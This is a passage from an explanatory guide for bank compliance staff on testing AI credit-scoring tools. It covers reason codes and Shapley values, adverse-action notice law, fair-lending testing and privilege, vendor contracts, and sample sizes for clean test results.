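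The purpose matters because, as the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies warn, even a fundamentally sound model carries high risk if a bank misapplies it. They advise further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use. The definition of failure matters too, because a committee that doesn't set one before launch will find it hard to agree later that the tool has failed.

Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) adds practical questions, including who owns the tool inside the bank, whether staff can override it and whether anyone tracks the overrides. It also describes how a tool can outgrow its purpose without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a bank might buy software to copy figures from financial statements. The software then starts flagging risks, and eventually the risk ratings follow its output.

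### Reading the documentation and the inputs

Compliance staff can look for these answers in the developers' documentation. It can be long, so a reader with limited time should start with the tool's purpose, its known limitations and the cases the developers excluded from the data. If they dropped every loan with a missing income figure, the model has learned nothing about applicants whose income is missing, even if its test results are good.

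The file is sometimes incomplete. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, reported in October 2026 that some firms had gaps in their records because they had no formal process to test, challenge and approve AI. SR 26-2 has only a short paragraph on documentation and doesn't list what the file should contain, so American banks have to specify this in their own policies. If the "limitations" section is blank, compliance staff can start by asking the developers why.

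The next step is to go through the inputs one at a time with a developer in the room. For each input, staff can ask:

- What exactly does the field contain, and who or what fills it in?
- Did the bank know this value on the day of the application?
- What does the software enter when the value is missing?
- Which way should the score move when the value rises, and why?
- Could an applicant recognise an error in it and get it corrected?

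Fields with simple names are often more complicated than they look. "Income" might mean what the applicant typed, what a payslip shows or what another model estimated from account transactions, and each is prone to different errors.

If a model has hundreds of inputs, staff can start with the most important ones and any that look odd. Developers often measure an input's importance by randomly shuffling its values among the applicants and recording how much accuracy the model loses. But an input that affects few people, such as a past bankruptcy, can rank near the bottom and still decide the outcome for all of them.

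### Trying cases by hand

Staff can also use the scenario-testing system to check their own understanding. A compliance officer can take ten real files and, before running them, write down whether each applicant will pass the cut-off and the main reason for any refusal. Suppose she expects the tool to refuse a man with two missed payments, but it approves him because the payments were six years old and the model doesn't count anything older than five. She has learned a rule she may have missed in the documentation, and she can now ask why the limit is five years.

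She can also change one input at a time, as in the direction check, but with many inputs she cannot try every combination. Explanation methods automate part of this work.

### How Shapley values divide up a score

The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses an idea from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. It divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score into one contribution from each input.

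Suppose a model has three inputs. A reference applicant uses 30% of her card limits, has missed no payments, has an eight-year credit history and scores 700. A second applicant uses 90% of his limits, has missed two payments, has a one-year history and scores 600, which is below the cut-off of 620. The method has to divide the 100-point difference among the three inputs.

The computer starts with the reference applicant and replaces her values with his, one after another, noting how the score changes. In this model, missed payments cost 40 points whenever they enter. High card use costs 20 points if the history is still long but 50 if it is already short, because the model treats the combination as especially risky. The order therefore matters, so the computer tries all six orders and takes the average:

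| Order of replacement | Card use | Missed payments | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use, payments, history | −20 | −40 | −40 |
| Card use, history, payments | −20 | −40 | −40 |
| Payments, card use, history | −20 | −40 | −40 |
| Payments, history, card use | −50 | −40 | −10 |
| History, card use, payments | −50 | −40 | −10 |
| History, payments, card use | −50 | −40 | −10 |
| Average | −35 | −40 | −25 |

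The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up exactly to the applicant's score: 700 − 40 − 35 − 25 = 600.

Three inputs give eight combinations of old and new values. Each additional input doubles that number, and 20 inputs give more than a million, so software usually estimates the averages or treats related inputs as one block. Most SHAP software also averages over many reference applicants instead of one.

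Any reference applicant would produce an exact sum, so the sum does not show that the bank chose a suitable one, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out. It also does not show which field to name when several form a block. For example, a large contribution from "card borrowing" could come from a high balance or a low limit, and an applicant would respond to these differently.

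### From contributions to reason codes

The software produces reason codes by ranking the inputs by how much each lowered the score, then translating the top ones into standard phrases. If the bank gives two reasons, this applicant's letter lists missed payments and high card use.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines in detail a procedure of this kind proposed by researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo. The procedure combines related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and reports the factors with the largest Shapley contributions.

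The phrases come from a separate table, which somebody has to write and update. If the developers replace an input and nobody updates the table, the letter can be wrong even if the calculation is right.

### Why two methods can name different reasons

In the example, SHAP ranks missed payments first. Another reasonable method measures how much the score would rise if one input changed to its reference value and the others stayed the same. Changing card use alone adds 50 points, while changing either of the other two inputs alone adds 40. This method therefore identifies card use as the main reason, even though the model and applicant are the same. SHAP ranks card use second because it splits the points lost to the risky combination of card use and credit history between those two inputs.

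Splitting a combined effect between two factors can keep both out of the letter. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to history and card use, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If a credit bureau got that figure wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

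Correcting one input at a time can fail too. If a model applies a penalty when either of two problems is present, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the method identifies neither as a cause. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the bank has to justify its choice by the purpose of the letter, because the mathematics does not determine which choice is right.

The reference also changes the result. US rules give two examples of acceptable methods for scoring systems. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. Suppose an applicant's points on a simple scorecard look like this:

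| | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 20 | 45 (gap 25) | 48 (gap 28) |
| Missed payments | 35 | 50 (gap 15) | 60 (gap 25) |
| Credit history | 15 | 25 (gap 10) | 50 (gap 35) |

The first comparison puts card use at the top of the letter and credit history last, while the second puts credit history first. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the cut-off, since people should learn from the letter where they fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile of every input.

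LIME, another method, makes slightly altered copies of the application, scores them and fits a simple formula to the results. A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), lists the weaknesses of such techniques. The explanations may not match what the model did, small changes in the data can alter them drastically, and there is no accepted measure of whether they are correct. The paper suggests that a bank may need several methods, because different readers need different things.

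### What the law requires a refusal to explain

The US duty to give reasons is still in force. The CFPB withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in 2025, and its 2026 rule removed the effects test, but according to Shanklin and colleagues neither step changed the notice requirements. The central requirement, which the CFPB (2022) quoted in a circular it has since withdrawn, is that the reasons must be specific and that a lender may not simply say the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

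The official interpretation, published as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, contains most of the detail that a tester needs:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It must state "age of automobile" if that was one, even if the applicant will not see the connection.
- The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. More than four reasons are unlikely to help.
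- If a rule refuses people automatically, for instance after a bankruptcy, the letter must name that factor.
- If an applicant passes the score and an underwriter then refuses, the reasons must come from the underwriter's review. If the score falls in a grey band and the underwriter refuses, they must come from both.
- Listing the factors that lowered a credit bureau's score does not satisfy the duty to explain the lender's own decision.

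The car-loan tool has a grey band, from 620 to 659, in which an underwriter makes the decision. Software that draws reasons only from the model will therefore produce an incomplete letter for everyone the underwriter turns down in that band.

Lenders may use methods other than the two above, and the interpretation expressly accepts any that produce substantially similar results. Both methods assume a scorecard that awards separate points for each factor, which many machine-learning models do not have. A bank that uses SHAP should therefore record why its results are accurate and how far they differ from those the two methods would give. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will add rights to an explanation, a correction and a human review for decisions about individuals, though according to Legal 500, a qualifying federal notice can make a second notice under state law unnecessary.

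In the European Union, the duties come from several laws. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where it permits such decisions, people can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) explain in *The explanation dialogues* that the right to an explanation appears in the regulation's preamble and not in the article that sets out these rules, which caused years of academic dispute. The EU's Court of Justice settled part of the dispute in February 2025, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people can ask which procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

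Two newer laws go further. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants a right to a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment and to a review of the decision. Member states must apply its rules from 20 November 2026. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. This right is in a different chapter from the duties that the EU postponed to December 2027, so a bank's lawyers should check which date applies to it.

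### Checking reason codes before launch

The scenario tests are the first check. They catch refusal reasons that come from the wrong step, provided the scenarios include refusals based on a policy rule, on the score and on an underwriter's decision.

The second check tests whether the factors named in each refusal letter were the main reasons for the model's score. The testers take 500 refused applications, replace the named factors with the reference values and score the files again. Then they do the same with an equal number of factors that the letter did not name. If the named factors were the main reasons, the first change should usually raise the score more. The testers then read the files where it does not. Some will contain combinations like the one in the three-input example, where the two methods disagree for a good reason, and others will be errors.

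In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), FinRegLab, an American research centre, and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with free ones, on credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably identified the inputs behind a refusal, others did not, and no tool was best for every task. A bank therefore has little basis for relying on a supplier's assurance that its product "provides reason codes" until the bank has tested the product on its own model.

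A third check is to repeat the calculation with another defensible reference and count how many letters change. The bank's choice of reference is probably acceptable if 30 of 500 applicants get a different first reason, but if 200 do, the letters depend more on the reference than on the applicants. Developers can also retrain the model with a different random starting point and compare the explanations. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) did this with 100 versions of a credit card model and ranked the inputs in each.

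Finally, somebody should compare the table of phrases with the list of inputs. Every input that can lower a score needs a phrase that describes it truthfully. The reviewer should look especially for inputs without one, because the software may silently skip to the next reason on the list.

### Whether explanations help people find faults

An accurate explanation of a tool helps reviewers little if they cannot use it to spot the tool's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, and the number of inputs shown also varied. Those who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting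 the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The participants were members of the public, but professionals have struggled as well. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) studied data scientists using explanation tools, including SHAP. Many trusted the charts too readily, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Research on legal and compliance staff is scarce. In the closest study, State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge explanations of loan refusals while taking the role of a bank's in-house legal consultant. Nine completed the questionnaire and six gave interviews. The experts found a SHAP chart of the whole model largely unhelpful, and their opinions of the charts for individual applicants ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". Several wanted plain text instead. They preferred counterfactual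 explanations, partly because a customer could use them to check whether the bank had entered the data correctly, but one participant saw no way to use them to assess discrimination.

The study tested what these experts understood. It didn't ask them to find a planted fault, so it can't show whether they would have caught one. Half of the refusals they saw were mistakes by the model, but this made little difference to their answers. One participant raised a doubt worth pursuing about the chart, which seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve an applicant's chances. A tester could settle this in two minutes by moving the balance and running the application again.

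An explanation is probably most useful for suggesting a question that staff can then answer by testing the tool itself. The same caution applies to written explanations from language models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these can sound like human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

### How well firms understand the tools they use

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA, found that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves. For systems from outside suppliers the figure was 24%, and most firms relied instead on the supplier's assurances and the contract, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems in the survey but 53% of those that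 firms rated most important, so much of the risk lies in the systems that firms understand least.

Lewis Silkin (2024) reported that 34% of firms in the 2024 survey claimed to understand their AI completely and 46% only partially. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used different questions, so their figures do not show a trend. The 2026 results also describe only the firms that took part, and most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). Firms rated themselves in both years.

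### Should important decisions use only models that people can read?

Some researchers think explanation methods solve the wrong problem. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that was always right would itself be a model, and the bank could use that instead. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. A reviewer can then see every reason for a decision without relying on a separate explanation that might be wrong.

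Readable models often predict nearly as well as opaque ones, though lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. Dressel and Farid (2018) studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending and that can draw on 137 pieces of information. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens (2023) compared readable and opaque models on nearly 100 datasets and found similar accuracy in almost 70% of them.

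In the remaining 30% or so, the opaque models did better, and in lending even a small difference can cost a lot of money. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans, and 5.2% default under the readable model compared with 5.0% under the complex one, a difference of 20 defaults. At the earlier rates of $6,000 lost on a default and $600 earned on a repaid loan, the readable model costs the bank $132,000 more. Borrowers are worse off too, because 20 more people default and 20 who would have repaid get no loan.

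Supervisors disagree about how well a firm must understand a model before using it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, and if the bank adds safeguards such as frequent stability tests and a way to switch the model off quickly. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and says a bank must not treat an outside supplier's model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands the model. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several firms said that tracing how inputs become outputs was no longer workable for the most complex AI, and that checks should focus on results. The FCA accepts that firms cannot always explain such systems in technical detail, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026),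 but it criticises firms that explain how a model works without showing that customers get good outcomes.

For a decision like the car loan, where the law requires true and specific reasons for every refusal, it seems fair to expect developers to justify using a complex model. Compliance staff can ask them to build the best readable model they can and report how the two models differ in defaults and money on the same out-of-time test. A model described as readable also needs scrutiny, because a scorecard with 60 inputs is hard for anyone to keep track of, and even a short one can contain a close proxy for race.

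### A challenge from start to finish

In an invented case, a compliance officer reviewing the inputs of the car-loan model finds "session_minutes", the time an applicant spends on the application form. The model gives lower scores to applicants who take longer. She suspects that older people take longer, and age is a protected characteristic under ECOA. In the bank's records, the median time is 14 minutes for applicants aged 62 or over and 9 minutes for everyone else.

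She asks the developers what this input adds to the other inputs in predicting repayment, and whether it relates to repayment in the same way for everyone. They answer that it is the fifth most important input. Among past borrowers, 8.8% of those who took more than ten minutes defaulted, compared with 4.9% of the rest. Removing it would reduce the K-S from 38.0 to 37.1.

This shows that the input predicts default, but she also asked why. According to the documentation, some of the training loans came through a car dealer, whose staff filled in the form with the customer sitting beside them. She asks for the same default rates, split between loans from the dealer and loans from the bank's website. Before seeing them, she writes down what she will conclude. If slow applicants default more often in both groups, she will accept that the input measures something real and turn to its effect on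 older people. If not, she will ask for the input to be removed.

| | Ten minutes or less | More than ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 320 of 8,000 defaulted (4%) | 80 of 2,000 defaulted (4%) |
| Dealer | 120 of 1,000 defaulted (12%) | 360 of 3,000 defaulted (12%) |
| Both | 440 of 9,000 defaulted (4.9%) | 440 of 5,000 defaulted (8.8%) |

Among both dealer and website applicants, slow applicants defaulted no more often than fast ones. Slow applicants had a higher default rate overall only because most of them came through the dealer, whose customers were riskier. The bank ended its contract with the dealer in 2025, so the new tool would penalise slow website applicants for defaults by dealer customers, who no longer apply.

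She also asks what the refusal letter would say. The table of phrases lists "incomplete application" for "session_minutes", so the letter would give that as the reason. That would be false, because these applicants had completed the form.

The developers remove the input and retrain the model. On website loans the K-S is 36.4 with the input and 36.3 without it, so the model loses almost no predictive power. When they run last quarter's 12,000 applications through both versions, 170 people gain an approval and 90 lose one. The officer reads 30 of the 90 files and finds ordinary reasons for refusal, mostly recent missed payments. The validators repeat the calibration check, the tests for gaps between groups and the reason-code checks on the new version, because the earlier results came from a model the bank will not launch. The officer files her question, the first answer, the table and the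 change with the model's documentation, so that the next person to propose a timing input can find them.

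## Who sees the results and who can stop a launch

The compliance officer who questioned "session_minutes" could see the default rates, talk to the developers and get the model changed. At many lenders, no single person can do all three. The staff who measure gaps between groups may have to keep their results from the developers, and a business executive may decide whether anyone follows their advice.

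The most detailed evidence comes from *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), in which Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people from the American financial industry for up to an hour each. By main role, the participants were 11 engineers, 10 people from third-party firms such as vendors, 7 lawyers and 7 regulators. The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, but interviewed nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator. Participants may also have left out sensitive details or made their employers look better than they are. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its lending regulation. The study is therefore good evidence of what happens at some lenders, but not of how common it is.

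### What lenders do about gaps

Every participant who worked for a lender covered by fair lending law described a designated fair lending team, and each lender had a required testing procedure. Otherwise, practice varied so much that one engineer doubted having seen two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in exactly the same way. Many firms graded their models before testing them, and tested underwriting and pricing models most thoroughly.

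Some of the methods are weak. One lawyer's institution compares the default rates a model predicts for each group with that group's past rates. If the predicted gap between groups is no wider than the past gap, the institution considers the model low risk. Suppose 12% of Black borrowers and 7% of white borrowers defaulted in the past, and the model predicts the same rates. The model passes, however large the gap in approval rates, and nobody learns whether another model would refuse fewer Black applicants who would have repaid.

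Most participants said that when a test found a gap, their main remedy was to remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A former regulator said that companies rarely go further than removing or changing inputs. A few firms trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the original.

Ordinary credit data can create gaps that the business doesn't need, as the rule on three years in the same job showed, and a lender can't know whether it has such a rule without testing for one. Even so, a lawyer at one bank saw little value in statistical tests of conventional models that use such data. The bank wasn't sure what it would change, and the lawyer found the legal expectations unclear.

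### When the business overrules the advice

One engineer described the fair lending team as a legal adviser whose advice the business may ignore. If an executive decides that a fairer model isn't worth the cost, company policy allows the original to go ahead, and the firm accepts the legal risk. Several other participants described the same arrangement. Without formal power, some staff rely on persuasion. One lawyer would ask colleagues whether they would want their grandmother to know what the company was doing.

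The business side also decides how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Black and colleagues found that firms nearly always settled this case by case. The former regulator knew of several companies that accepted no loss at all. In the car-loan example from the section on unequal outcomes, this limit would determine which model the bank launches:

| Largest acceptable fall in K-S | Model the bank would choose | Ratio for Black applicants |
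|---|---|---|
| None | Existing model | 0.75 |
| 2% | A | 0.79 |
| 5% | B | 0.86 |

The person who sets the limit therefore has at least as much influence as the people who run the search.

An executive who treats a legal violation as just another cost will also decide differently when enforcement changes. Suppose a fairer model would reduce annual profit by $150,000, and a legal case over the existing one would cost $2.5 million, the amount Earnest paid. If the executive puts the chance of such a case at 10% a year, the expected annual cost is $250,000, and the fairer model is cheaper. If the chance is 2%, the expected cost falls to $50,000 and the existing model is cheaper, although it treats applicants the same way as before. A lawyer should object to this reasoning, because a low chance of getting caught doesn't make an unlawful model lawful.

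That chance has probably fallen. The OCC and the FDIC stopped examining banks for disparate impact in the summer of 2025, as Alix (2025) reports in *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Participants in the interview study said that examinations drove their work far more than lawsuits did, so their main motive has weakened. The lawyers and consultants Alix spoke to expected most banks to continue testing, because some states still enforce these rules and a later administration may look back at this period. These are forecasts, though, from people who advise banks on compliance for a living.

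Staff lack the standing for effective challenge if an executive can ignore their advice. A bank can make overruling them harder while leaving the final decision to the business. For example, it can require the executive to sign a statement describing the gap, the available alternative, its cost and the reason for rejecting it. It can also let the head of compliance delay a launch until a committee outside the business unit has read that statement.

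### The barrier between developers and testers

Many participants said that developers at their firms had no access to data on applicants' race or sex. The legal reason is the ban on disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Under the amended Regulation B, a lender may consider any information it obtains, as long as it doesn't use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis (Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* quotes the text). That provision doesn't require firms to withhold the data from developers. Firms do so as a precaution, because developers who never see applicants' race can't easily build it into a model. Many firms go further and assume that protected data must not influence development at all, a reading that Black and colleagues reject.

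At some firms, the barrier also covers the test results. One engineer described developers who were told to change a model but weren't allowed to see the analysis. In the car-loan example, the fair lending team might trace most of the gap to the number of years in the current job but tell the developers only that the model failed. The developers then remove a different input that looks risky to them, retrain the model and send it back, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.76. They could repeat this for months. Another engineer wanted developers to consider fairness while building a model, and left the company partly because its fair lending staff were reluctant even to talk.

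Some firms compromise by letting the developers do both jobs in sequence. They finish the best model they can, formally end that stage, and only then test it for disparate impact. This keeps development and testing separate without requiring a second team to learn how the model works.

One institution gives its developers a bias estimator, a program that reports basic information about gaps between groups without revealing anyone's race or ethnicity. The institution limits the number of runs because a developer who tried 150 versions of a model could infer demographic information. For instance, a developer could exclude one postcode at a time and work out from each change in the gap where Black applicants live. The limit also prevents developers from searching through thousands of models, so someone with access to the protected data still has to run that search.

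At another firm, lawyers and compliance staff approved an automated search for fairer models that uses protected data only to compare models after training. The program varies the inputs and settings, measures the gap between groups in each model and uses the results to select the next combination. An engineer elsewhere found adversarial debiasing, which uses protected data during training, far more effective than removing one input at a time, but many firms consider it too legally risky.

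More modestly, the fair lending team could tell developers which inputs contribute most to a gap, without sharing any applicant's data. Before the first test, the bank's lawyers should decide whether to allow this, because developers left waiting for an answer will start guessing.

### What legal privilege protects

Lawyers can restrict access to the results further. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from opponents in a lawsuit if those communications were made to obtain legal advice. Some firms have their lawyers commission bias tests so that the results count as part of that advice.

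In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's hiring software disadvantages people who are Black, disabled or over 40. In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California denied their request for the company's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, that the overall purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that no regulator had received the results.

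The applicants argued that privilege covers communications, not facts or computer code, and that Workday gave it up by advertising its bias testing in a fact sheet. The judge held that Workday did not lose the privilege just by mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit. The district judge let the decision stand in June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

The protection covered the lawyers' choices about what to test and how, along with the code and results, but Workday did not claim it for raw applicant data. The company had to hand over federal filings about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, warns that a company risks losing the privilege if it cites good test results in its defence. Routine compliance tests, or tests prepared for a regulator, would probably not qualify. The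 ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Privilege can also keep findings from the people who could act on them. Workday restricted the data, code and results to those who needed them for legal advice. If a company's lawyers share such results with its product team to improve the tool, an opponent can argue that the test served a business purpose. The lawyers can instead tell the developers what to change without explaining why, but then the developers still lack the analysis. Houston Harbaugh recommends keeping privileged tests separate from tests for regulatory compliance. A bank that does so should make sure someone who can delay a launch reads the privileged report.

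Regulation B also gives lenders a narrower privilege for voluntary self-tests. The CFPB's official text limits it to tests that check compliance with ECOA and produce information the lender could not get from its loan files, such as the results of sending in fictitious applicants. If the test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege.

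A paired test with invented applications might therefore qualify, but an adverse impact ratio calculated from past applications would not. The privilege also doesn't apply to lawsuits brought only under state law. That limit matters more now because, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the risk has moved from federal supervision to state enforcement and private lawsuits. Reed Smith's *Liability for Discrimination Claims Based Upon Revised Regulation C*, an older note to clients, called the self-test privilege "of little value" because of its many exceptions and recommended attorney-client privilege instead. But the self-test privilege has an advantage for applicants because it requires the lender to fix a likely violation, whereas attorney-client privilege can protect a bad result that nobody acts on.

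### The argument that testing creates evidence

One lawyer in the interview study pointed out that testing when the law doesn't require it can add legal risk. If a bank measures a ratio of 0.75 and launches anyway, it has a document showing that it knew about the gap, which it wouldn't have if it had never calculated the ratio. A plaintiff can show that document to a jury unless it is privileged.

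But the bank still has its loan files, and a plaintiff's expert may be able to calculate much the same ratio from them. A disparate-impact claim doesn't depend on whether the lender knew about the gap. Massachusetts also treated Earnest's failure to test as an unfair or deceptive practice in its own right. A test result is most damaging if the bank did nothing about it, but a record of finding a gap and reducing it helps the bank's defence.

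These replies are strongest for mortgages, and for lenders in states that enforce disparate-impact rules. For a car lender in a state without such rules, testing now has less legal benefit, and the cautious lawyer has a point about legal risk. But without testing, the lender would not know whether it refuses people who would have repaid. If it does test, it should decide beforehand which results would lead to a change and set aside time and money to make one, so that a bad result isn't ignored.

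### Tools from outside suppliers

A bank may have to test a model it bought without seeing the supplier's code, training data or method. The supplier may also have less reason than the bank to look for discrimination. Black and colleagues note that the fair lending regime covers lenders but not companies that sell credit scores, so a bank can be responsible for a model whose workings it has never seen.

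Responsibility for the data can also be unclear. In the Workday case, the judge found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that customers own their content under Workday's standard contract. Yet according to Maatman and colleagues, some third parties that received subpoenas said the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. A buyer should establish before launch who keeps which records. It should also ask whether it may see the supplier's bias tests, because a supplier that relies on privilege may refuse.

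A bank with access only to the model's outputs can still run most of the tests described so far, including paired applications and comparisons between groups. But it can't remove an input and retrain the model, so it can't search for a less discriminatory version. If the supplier adds its own data about applicants, the bank may not be able to vary those inputs either.

Tests of outputs can also mislead if the test cases differ from the people the tool will serve, as *P2NIA* (2025) demonstrates. Suppose a bank tests a tool only on existing customers, because it has their files. The tool approves 90% of white customers and 84% of Black customers, a ratio of 0.93. Among new applicants, it approves 60% of white people and 42% of Black people. If new applicants make up half of each group after launch, the overall rates are 75% and 63%, and the ratio is 0.84. *P2NIA* proposes that the model's owner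 release artificial data that mimic the model's behaviour without exposing real people. The bank would still have to check that the data match what the tool does.

A contract can fill some of these gaps:

| What the bank cannot do alone | What it can ask for |
|---|---|
| Find out which inputs cause a gap | A list of inputs and the effect of removing each one |
| Search for a fairer version | Several candidate models to test, or retraining without inputs the bank names |
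| Judge whom the model learned from | The period, source and exclusions of the training data |
| Run enough test cases | A test system with enough free queries |
| Know that it tested the version in use | Version numbers, notice of changes and time to retest |
| Answer a lawsuit or a regulator | Agreed periods for keeping data, and help with producing it |

A large supplier may refuse a small bank most of this. The bank can then buy elsewhere or use the tool only for cases it could test. It is still better placed than most outside auditors, because it can ask for access before it signs. *Access Denied* (2025) describes how companies and public bodies keep their prediction-based decisions secret, and how public bodies rarely share information about them even under freedom of information laws.

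### Is the test meant to find faults or to fill a file?

One engineer told Black and colleagues that many institutions want a "credible performance" of searching for alternatives, mainly to satisfy the regulator. The search typically produces a memo justifying a model with a disparate impact. According to a lawyer at a third-party firm, the memo describes the model, its inputs, its performance and the test results, and states whether the search found viable alternatives and why the institution did or didn't adopt them.

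A careful search and a token one can produce the same memo. Wanting to satisfy an examiner doesn't make a search worthless, either. One of the most thorough searches in the study was partly meant to show that the firm could not have done any better. To tell the two apart, compliance staff can look at the records behind the memo:

- When did the firm set the pass marks and the acceptable loss of accuracy? If the date is later than the first results, somebody may have chosen figures that the model already met.
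- Could the search have succeeded? If developers tried 20 models and would accept no loss of accuracy, they were unlikely to find an alternative.
- What did earlier tests change? Staff can count how many of the last 20 launches the firm altered, delayed or cancelled because of a test. Black and colleagues planned to ask engineers how often a fairer model had replaced the original, but they do not publish a count.
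- Did anyone test for problems that examiners don't ask about? One engineer said that firms mostly tested for gaps by race and sex and had little interest in other protected groups, because the regulators were satisfied.

If none of the last 20 tests changed anything, the developers may be very good, or the review team may be missing faults. The bank can check by giving the team a copy of an old model with a fault they don't know about, such as an input that closely tracks race. If the team approves it, the earlier clean results are worth rechecking.

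## Rare cases and what a clean test result proves

If a team finds no faults, the tool may be good, or the team may have checked too few cases. The rarer the fault the bank wants to rule out, the more cases the team needs to check, and a lawyer can calculate the number on paper.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers draw 600 recent applications at random, run them through the car-loan tool and work out the correct decision for each by hand. The tool gets all 600 right. If its true failure rate is p, it handles one application correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent applications with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the highest failure rate at which they would still get a clean result 5% of the time:

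(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. Doctors use it for complications they have not yet seen, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients.

If a tool passes all 600 test cases, its true failure rate could still be 3/600, or 0.5%. At that rate, it would make about 1,000 wrong decisions in 200,000 applications. The true number may be far lower, even zero. The test only makes rates above 0.5% implausible, because a tool with a rate that high would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

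| Clean cases | Failure rate could be as high as | Wrong decisions in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean cases. At ten minutes each, reviewing them by hand would take 5,000 hours. A bank can realistically review that many cases only for checks a computer can do, such as whether each refusal letter names the policy rule that caused the refusal. For everything else, the launch paper should state which failure rate the test has ruled out.

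A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 0.8% for 600 cases. To get back to 0.5%, the testers would need about 950 cases with no more than one failure. They should set the sample size before testing, because people who keep adding cases until the figure looks acceptable will understate the failure rate.

### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule assumes the testers drew the cases from real use, so passing 200 scenarios chosen by staff does not show a failure rate below 1.5% among real applicants.

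The cases must also be independent. Suppose the 600 applications came through 60 car dealers, and a fault in the data feed affects either all of a dealer's customers or none of them. The testers have then in effect checked only 60 cases, and the limit is 5%. Such clusters are easy to overlook. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how reproducible fairness tests are, one comparison of hospital readmissions included a racial group whose 31 readmissions came from only 24 patients.

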